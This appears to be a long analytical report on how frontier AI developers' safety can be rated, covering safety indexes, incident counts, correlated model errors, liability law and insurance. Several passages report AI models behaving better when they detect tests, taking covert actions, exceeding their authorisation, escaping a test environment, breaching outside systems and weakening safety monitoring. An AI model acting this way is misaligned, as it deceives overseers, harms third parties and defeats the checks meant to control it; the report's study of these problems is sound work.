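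The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers rather than their models. Its president, Max Tegmark, has described the purpose as encouraging a race to the top on safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the grades are based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. Five of the nine companies also completed a survey from the institute.

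Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave its three top companies these grades, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reported the overall scores for 2026, on a scale where 4 is an A:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
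| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall score, summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Overall score, summer 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |

The other six companies failed on existential safety, which means their preparations for keeping control of much more powerful systems. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F in a year. The three leaders kept their order, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind narrowed the gap. Anthropic's gain of 0.02 is too small to mean anything. The institute had used 33 indicators for seven companies in 2025, so part of the change in scores may come from changes to the index.

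These grades show buyers which companies publish their safety plans and have made commitments that outsiders can check. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and all three leaders got their best grade in that area. The grades show much less about how often a company's agents do harm. INPO's inspectors visit nuclear plants and watch people work, whereas the institute's reviewers mostly read what companies have written. A company could write an excellent plan and follow it badly. eWeek similarly called the index more useful for judging suppliers' governance than for ranking products.

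The reviewers' evidence also goes out of date quickly. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few companies scored above a C in the December 2025 edition. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, the evidence for that edition ended on 8 November, so it did not cover Google's Gemini 3 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

### Models that recognise a test

A car cannot make itself stronger during a crash test, but carmakers can program cars to perform better on other tests. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model might also detect a test and behave better during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

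In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues examined whether models can tell a test from real use. They collected 1,000 conversations and records of agents at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was the chance that it would give a random test a higher likelihood than a random piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, which can probably do better.

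Recognising a test matters for safety ratings only if it changes how a model behaves, and OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They behaved better when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and worse when the researchers weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models believing they were being tested, but the researchers could not say how much.

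Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that takes more risks when it believes nothing is at stake would behave worse in an obvious simulation than in real use, so recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's score. But it does make any score a less reliable guide to how the model will behave for customers.

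Testers can hide their questions, which stops developers from training on the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in October that 60% of its main index of model abilities now came from tests with private questions or answers. But hidden questions can still look different from ordinary work. When a model's weights are not public, Artificial Analysis also has to send the requests for its safety ranking to the company's own service, whereas IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and take it away.

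### Ratings that expire in weeks

A crash rating usually lasts for years, until the maker redesigns the car. A test result for an AI model can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and replaced it with a newer Astra in mid-November. The first version's guessing rate of 50% was published on 28 October, and by 17 November the newer version had a rate of 59%. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in seven weeks.

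Even a single version of a model can perform differently depending on how much effort the customer sets it to put into a task, and more effort does not always help. On a test of reasoning about long documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its high effort setting and 28.0% at extra-high. A buyer would need a rating for the particular setting, instructions and tools they use.

Automated tests partly solve this, because a firm like Artificial Analysis can test a new model on the day it comes out. Expert reviews of a company take months, though the company's management probably changes more slowly than its models.

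### Tests that companies run on themselves

Developers publish many safety results of their own, and they decide what to test and how to count. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found in archived copies of the page that OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later that day. The change increased the reported reduction from 66% to 79%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the available model's performance.

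That may well be true, but customers couldn't check it or reconcile the 2% with the 50% that Artificial Analysis later measured for the same model. Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only from questions the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate is bound to be higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. Both figures can be accurate because they rest on different questions, tools and definitions. But a buyer who compared OpenAI's 2% with Argon's 4% would get the ranking badly wrong.

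OpenAI also reported a test of whether agents go beyond what they are authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. It built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. With the public product's safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

The gap is large enough to suggest a real improvement on this problem. But finding no cases doesn't rule out the risk, just as a few miles without a death don't show that a robotaxi is safe. If an agent passes all 300 cases in a test, its true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent that performs a million such tasks would exceed its scope about 10,000 times. OpenAI had also designed the test around a known failure, which is sensible engineering, but we can learn little from it about failures nobody has seen yet. The comparison covered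 only OpenAI's own models, so nobody could use it to choose between OpenAI and a rival.

### Nineteen incidents against four

Real incidents avoid some of these problems because nobody stages them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September, all break-ins during cybersecurity tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

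The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident counts is too large to be luck. If each new incident were equally likely to come from either company, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur only about once in 400 tries. The 23 incidents would be enough to rank the two companies if the incidents were comparable.

The companies did not count the same things. OpenAI's disclosures include a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal and, in a report it issued on 20 October, agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Anthropic's four cases all came from one kind of exercise, in which it had told models to attack targets that the models treated as simulated. They do not include an incident that UK government testers reported. Customers who will never run such tests learn little from these break-ins, because they depend on how well a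 company isolates its tests as well as on what its models do.

Companies also find and disclose different shares of their incidents. A developer that reads its agents' records will discover misbehaviour that a less careful one misses. Disclosure can also be late. OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, so a count made in August would have missed it.

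Exposure matters too, as it does with reports of drug side effects. Here is one set of invented figures that would produce the actual counts:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 100 million | 20 million |
| True incidents per million tasks | 0.25 | 1 |
| True incidents | 25 | 20 |
| Share found and published | 76% | 20% |
| Published incidents | 19 | 4 |

In this invented example, Company B is four times as dangerous per task as Company A but has published about a fifth as many incidents. Different figures could make A the more dangerous company, and readers cannot tell from the published counts alone which set of figures is closer to the truth.

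### How many agent tasks it would take

Suppose the companies did agree on a definition, searched equally hard and published their exposure. If one had a true rate of one incident per million agent tasks and the other had two, they would need about 68 incidents between them under the counting rule. The number of tasks each company's agents would have to perform is

68 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 23 million

At a million tasks a day each, that takes a little over three weeks. If incidents were a thousand times rarer, at one and two per billion tasks, the companies would need about 62 years. At a hundred million tasks a day each, they would need about seven and a half months.

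Developers may replace a model before it has had enough incidents to compare it with another. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's leading model for about 75 days. If two models lasted that long at a million tasks a day, and one had twice the incident rate of the other, they could be told apart only if the safer one had at least 0.3 incidents per million tasks. Pooling data from successive versions would give more incidents to compare, but it would measure the company's average over a period rather than the product on sale.

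So AI agents resemble cars in some of their failures and airlines in others. Deleted files, invented facts and small breaches of instructions are probably common enough to rank models while customers are still using them. Disasters that killed many people would, like plane crashes, be too rare to use for ranking, and nobody would want to wait for enough of them to compare models.

### Whether buyers respond

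Artificial Analysis says it published its safety ranking to help users and decision-makers choose models. Duong and Scott showed that car-safety awards change what people buy, but nobody seems to have shown yet that AI safety rankings have the same effect.

It would be hard to show that a model's guessing rate affects its sales, because AI companies change so much at once. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, the new model cost 20% less, scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis's main index, and had a guessing rate of 59%, up from 50%. If sales rose afterwards, the lower price and greater ability might have outweighed customers' dislike of guessing, or customers might not have known or cared about it. A study like Duong and Scott's would need sales data for a model whose rating changed while the model itself stayed the same.

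Some buyers may take guessing into account without realising it, because one minus the guessing rate makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis's main index, which people use to compare models' general ability. Carbon scored 60 on that index in November. If it had guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have lost about 2.4 points and fallen below Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59. A developer that cares about its ranking therefore has a small reason to reduce guessing, even if no customer looks up the rate.

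Sellers' behaviour gives a few more hints about what customers want. Google followed Argon with Carbon, which guesses almost three times as often but answers 10 percentage points more questions correctly. That would have been an odd choice if customers had wanted the least guessing above all, though Carbon also has the better net score. OpenAI included favourable figures on false answers and on agents that overstep in the announcement of its new model, so it evidently thinks its customers care about both.

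Some companies, on the other hand, do not seem worried about staying silent on safety. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. By the unravelling argument, a company that feared losing customers would answer. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F overall, perhaps partly because their silence left reviewers with less evidence. Either way, the three apparently expected an F to harm them less than answering would.

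## Frontier AI: shared suppliers, spillovers and liability

A developer that doesn't mind a bad safety grade can still be harmed by another company's failure. A fault at a common supplier could affect several developers at once, and an accident at one developer could lead to new rules for all of them. If a developer's own model hurts someone, what the developer has to pay depends on law that courts and legislatures are still working out.

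### What rival developers share

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Google designs its own, but TSMC makes those too. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, nearly every developer would run short of chips. The shortage would slow the industry without making any model more dangerous.

A fault in the chips or their software could change how models behave, but developers don't all use the same hardware. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In August 2025 a bug in the software for Google's chips sometimes made Claude produce the wrong words, but the bug didn't affect copies of Claude running on other chips.

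Outages at shared internet services have already disrupted several AI developers at once. On 18 November 2025 an oversized configuration file crashed part of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. For several hours many people could reach neither OpenAI's ChatGPT nor Claude, and a business that kept one as a backup for the other would have lost access to both.

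Developers also rely on the same open-source software and buy training data from the same contractors. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects other software to AI models. One affected company was Mercor, a contractor whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a single attack put several rivals' training secrets at risk. Developers can also endanger the services they share. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face (The Framework, 2026). Many companies download models from Hugging Face, and a worse breach could have let someone tamper with those models.

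Developers depend less on any of these suppliers than airlines depend on air traffic control. An airline can't fly across the United States without the FAA's controllers, and a failure of their system grounds every airline. A developer can rent computers from another cloud company, and Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centres. Shared training data is much harder to avoid. Developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, so their models could have the same weaknesses even if the companies had no supplier in common.

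### Different models, same mistakes

Researchers can test this by checking whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but on average they agreed 60% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, chance agreement was 12.7% and actual agreement was 42%.

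Buying from two developers did little to avoid shared errors. In the four-option dataset, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Accuracy made a bigger difference, as the estimates imply about 13.5 points more agreement if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

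Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 newer models in all 703 possible pairs on ten sets of questions. They looked at cases where at least one of the two models was wrong, and counted how often both had given the same wrong answer. They then estimated how often this would happen by chance, allowing for the fact that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Their measure of shared failure was

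κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

which is 0 if two models fail together no more often than chance predicts. The average was about 0.14. If chance predicts the same wrong answer in 10% of cases, a κ of 0.14 means it happens in about 23%.

Tieman and Markou also measured how alike two models' writing was by checking how much space they saved by compressing the models' answers together. κ averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicted. Part of that excess must come from questions that are hard for every model, because the estimate of chance uses each model's overall error rate, as if all questions were equally hard.

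Programs that AI agents write also tend to fail together. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 programs to the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. In testing, several programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times if failures had been independent. The specification came from a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs by different human programmers also failed together more often than they would have by chance.

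Having several systems vote is a common safety measure, but shared errors weaken it. Suppose three programs each pass 90% of tests. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass 97.2%. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems and found that three-program votes gained only 43% of what independence would have given. At that rate, the vote in the example would pass about 93%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies that use AI to write software, defend it and attack it to find holes. The attacker may miss the holes that the builder left.

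The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are the hardest to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But the human figures come from different questions, and when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

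Researchers disagree about how much harm this sameness does. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of job applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that someone will be shut out everywhere, and conclude that the usual objections to it are weaker than critics suppose. Good human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants. But Hedden and Raghavan are writing about decisions such as hiring and lending. A security hole in every company's software does a different kind of harm, because an attacker who finds it once can use it everywhere.

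An attack method that fools one company's agent can also fool another's, as often happened in the public competition that Zou and colleagues described. A developer that discovers such a method can therefore help its rivals by warning them, but it has to do so privately because a public warning would also help attackers.

Developers still have plenty to compete on, even where their models share weaknesses. Guessing rates on Artificial Analysis's test range from 4% to 59%, so models trained on much the same text can differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer.

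### One agent's breach, everyone's regulator

Australia offers the clearest example of spillover in AI. After OpenAI disclosed that its agent had breached the Medicare portal, the government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The regulator would be able to penalise any AI company that broke mandatory security and safety rules, refused independent checks of its models or was slow to report a cybersecurity incident. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

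Anthropic and Google had nothing to do with the Medicare portal, but those rules would apply to them. The breach also led to closer scrutiny of approvals for companies that want to build data centres in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor, so an accident doesn't have to do much damage to lead to rules for a whole industry.

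Australia was already preparing national AI standards and might have created a regulator anyway, but the review and the timing of the announcement suggest that OpenAI's breach prompted the government to act when it did.

In the United States it is harder to trace new rules to any single company. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face incident, but politicians from both parties were drafting AI bills at the time. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Although nothing had gone wrong, officials who had dismissed the risks of AI in general began to take them seriously after one company showed what its model could do.

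By the autumn several developers had disclosed incidents. On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to senators that "leading AI companies" had broken the public's trust "time and again", and asked for binding standards for all advanced AI. Their letter named no company (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force responded to a breach that Anthropic had disclosed by warning all developers to report incidents immediately. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The campaigners and the task force treated developers as a group, as outsiders do in a reputation commons. But because so many developers were at fault, it's impossible to say how much of this pressure each would have faced for its own incidents.

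Officials can also single out a company. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI alone from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If courts agreed, OpenAI's rivals would gain from the restriction.

### Why share prices don't settle it

Barnett and King's method, which tracked rival chemical companies' shares for five days after each accident, would be hard to apply to the AI incidents of 2026. Some leading developers had no publicly traded shares that summer. At Google and Meta, AI is one business among several, so a small fall in the share price after a rival's accident would be hard to separate from movements caused by advertising and other news.

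An event study also requires the date when investors learned of the accident, but developers disclosed some incidents months late and close together. If Anthropic reports a break-in on Monday and Google reports one on Thursday, share-price changes over the five days after the first report could reflect both. Researchers could study suppliers such as Nvidia instead, but a fall in Nvidia's shares might reflect fears about AI safety or about falling demand for chips.

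### Customers who can switch

An accident might also send a developer's customers to its rivals. Households worried about their local nuclear plant could not switch suppliers, but AI customers can switch more easily than most. Amazon and Microsoft sell models from several developers through the same cloud accounts. A business can often switch to another developer's model by changing a few lines of software, though it has to test the new model on its own tasks first.

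But customers can switch to a safer developer only if there is one. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into outside systems, so switching among the three would have made little sense. The break-ins also didn't harm ordinary customers, so few had a reason of their own to leave.

Airlines' share prices tend to rise after a rival's small accident and fall after a very deadly one. If AI follows the same pattern, a coding agent that deletes its customers' files will help rival developers, while an AI disaster that kills people will hurt every developer. Developers would then have reason to compete on preventing small failures and to help one another prevent large ones.

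### Suits by users

Most lawsuits testing AI companies' liability for physical harm concern harm to chatbots' own users. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 parents in California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, and OpenAI denied responsibility.

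Winning such a case is worth little if the company can't pay. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion according to Futurism, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December it said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually must share what is left with its other creditors. Google and Microsoft have far more money, but the damages from a large disaster could be more than even they could pay.

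European law is stricter on some of these harms. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury, recognised psychological harm or damage to private property has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it. Businesses and people whose only loss is financial can't claim under the directive.

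In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the content of its AI search summaries, although Google argued that users could check the answers themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". By that reasoning, a developer in Google's position can't avoid liability by blaming the model or the reader.

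### Customers sign contracts, strangers don't

When an AI agent damages a customer's business, the contract between the customer and the developer usually decides who pays. These contracts commonly limit what the developer owes, often to about a year's fees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use them to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can barely test the underlying model, let alone fix it. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. Customers know about the limit when they buy, so a developer that trusted its agents could compete on safety by offering to cover more of the loss than its rivals do.

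People outside the contract haven't agreed to any limit on liability. The Australian health department, for example, had no contract for the agent that entered its portal. Such victims can sue, but in most American cases they would have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law suits a technology that may hurt strangers even when everyone is careful. Suppose an AI agent business has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage, and reasonable precautions cut this to 1%. A company that takes those precautions still causes $50 million of expected harm a year, but owes nothing for it under negligence law. Under strict liability, which applies to ultra-hazardous activities, the company would owe the full amount. This would give it a reason to run fewer risky agents as well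 as to run each one carefully.

American courts also have to decide which company to blame. The developer trains the model, another business may connect it to customer accounts, and an employee there gives it instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for dividing responsibility among them. This is a problem for the Trump administration's position, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, agrees that liability could restrain AI companies but thinks Congress or the courts would have to change the law first.

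Criminal law also has a gap, because most hacking offences require human intent. If an agent breaks into a portal without anyone telling it to, there may be nobody to charge. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

### Bills that would change who pays

Since January 2026, a company sued in California can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. The state's main frontier AI law deals with transparency and whistleblower protection. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have clarified when developers were liable for certain catastrophes.

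The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule would suit a case like the Medicare breach well, because the victim wouldn't have to show what OpenAI should have done differently or what anyone intended. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Other members of Congress want narrower changes. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed criminal and civil liability for the developers and operators of agents that hack (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Future of Life Institute has written a model bill for states that would treat frontier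 models as products and let a victim recover the whole loss from any responsible company, leaving the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in her RISE Act, which concerns AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The bill, which VentureBeat described as limited liability in return for transparency, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models. Customers would learn more about the product, but a company that disclosed a weakness would have less reason to fix it.

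OpenAI's proposal for federal rules accepts that developers should be liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the proposal states only this principle and leaves others to write the liability standard. The details matter a great deal for pooling incident reports, because companies will share fewer of them if plaintiffs can demand them. Yet the task force expects companies to report incidents immediately.

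### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance premiums could make developers feel the effect of future liability sooner, but insurers have so far been wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A business with such a clause in its general policy has no cover if its chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, unless it buys separate insurance.

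Several start-ups now sell that separate cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reviews the market. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for one of the start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The customers are mostly businesses that use AI or sell products built on it. A small vendor can show buyers a policy as evidence that an outsider has examined the risk, much as a carmaker can show a crash-test award.

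The largest developers can't get enough insurance. Trout writes that insurers are balking at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI and Anthropic already face, which involve much less damage than a catastrophe would. Google and Microsoft insure themselves through subsidiaries they own, which spreads the cost over time but doesn't bring in an independent inspector.

A company that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model could do $500 billion of harm. A precaution that reduced the probability of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million. If the precaution cost $100 million, a company that cared only about its own losses wouldn't take it. Reddy, in a post on nuclear insurance, goes further and says that beyond the point of bankruptcy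 extra safety saves the firm nothing. That is true of precautions that would shrink a disaster from $500 billion to $200 billion, since the company would be ruined either way, but not of precautions that make the disaster less likely.

Insurers also have to estimate the risk. Trout argues that this is easier than it sounds, because they can test an AI system by attacking it, which nobody could safely do to a reactor. He also points to the early nuclear insurers, who had almost no accidents to learn from but whose estimate turned out to be roughly right. They expected one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while an official report of the time put it at one in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years rather than every 200.

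That record is encouraging, but reactors stayed much the same for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in use. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two legal scholars whom Trout sets out to answer, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Insurance against hacking provides some evidence for their view. After an attack, insurers have sometimes sent lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written account of its mistakes could help someone sue it. This reduces what the insurer pays, but it also prevents anyone from learning from the attack. Trout accepts this and proposes requiring disclosure by law.

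### Nuclear insurance as a model

Trout proposed a fuller scheme in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It borrows from nuclear law and would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, even if it hadn't been careless. Victims therefore wouldn't have to work out whether to sue the developer, the cloud company or the business that ran the agent. In return, the law would cap what the developer owed, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to that amount.

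In his 2026 article, Trout says the best insurer would be a mutual owned by the developers, like the one that covers American nuclear plants. Each developer would pay a premium based on its risk and how much it used its models. The mutual could inspect its members, fund safety research and demand improvements from the worst, since all members would pay for an accident. Without a mutual, Trout expects each developer to leave that work to its rivals, although an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt them all. If developers refused to form one, the government could make them buy cover from a joint pool of ordinary insurers.

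The main objection is to the cap, as it is with the Price-Anderson Act, because developers would still spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes. International nuclear agreements add layers of government money so that victims get more. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country concerned adds at least €500 million and the member countries together add at least €300 million. These minimums total €1.5 billion, which would cover only a small part of the losses in an AI disaster as costly as the ones Trout has in mind. He puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion and that of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion.

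In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed a way to make AI companies pay for the risk of disasters too costly for them to cover. He suggested that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Suppose such accidents are 1,000 times as common as a related disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the company paid an extra $1 billion after each one, it would pay the disaster's expected cost while it still had the money. But nobody knows the real ratio, and if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the damages will be too.

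Victims also have to prove where the harm came from. When a reactor leaks, investigators can trace the radiation. If someone uses a model's advice to make a weapon, several steps and people may separate the developer from the victims, as Reddy points out. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and companies could disagree about what counts as an AI incident. An agent that enters the wrong system and leaves without copying anything may or may not count.

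A shared fund would work differently for frontier AI than for American nuclear power because it would have far fewer members. In the nuclear scheme, a company with one reactor pays only about 1% of the shared bill for its own accident. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If they split the bill equally, each would pay 20%. The developer at fault would therefore bear a much larger share than the nuclear company does, and the others would have a much stronger reason to monitor it.

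But insurance works best when members suffer losses at different times. If several developers' models had the same flaw, or relied on the same compromised software, the companies paying for one accident could face claims of their own at the same time.

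## How AI companies treat safety now, and the case for each arrangement

Frontier AI developers have no mutual insurer to make them inspect one another, but they already work together on some safety problems. They also use safety to attract customers, staff and investors, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to compete on safety. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom in which companies neglect safety to get ahead.

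Two months later, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages rivals to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

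This argument relies less on customers than Savage's model does. People who work in AI can judge a developer's safety practices better than most buyers can, and developers compete hard to hire them. But recruits can reward only the practices they know about, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He also acknowledges that a company leading the field can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards but makes AI advance faster.

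Anthropic also talked to investors about safety. On 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In its prospectus, the company was more guarded and warned that its safeguards might not be adequate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company also listed its stance on safety as a political risk.

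OpenAI also advertises safety, for example through the test results in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. But it compared the model with its own earlier model, and Amodei's remarks to investors did not call any rival less safe.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Their main objection is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, yet races to achieve it first.

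The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

Max Tegmark also signed the statement, although his Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the best grade of any developer in July. His signature is consistent with that grade, because the best company in a group can still be unsafe, and even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety. A customer choosing between developers needs to know which is safer, but the signatories don't compare them on safety, and they say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too.

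The next day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure. This only partly answers the signatories, whose complaint is that the company has already weakened earlier promises.

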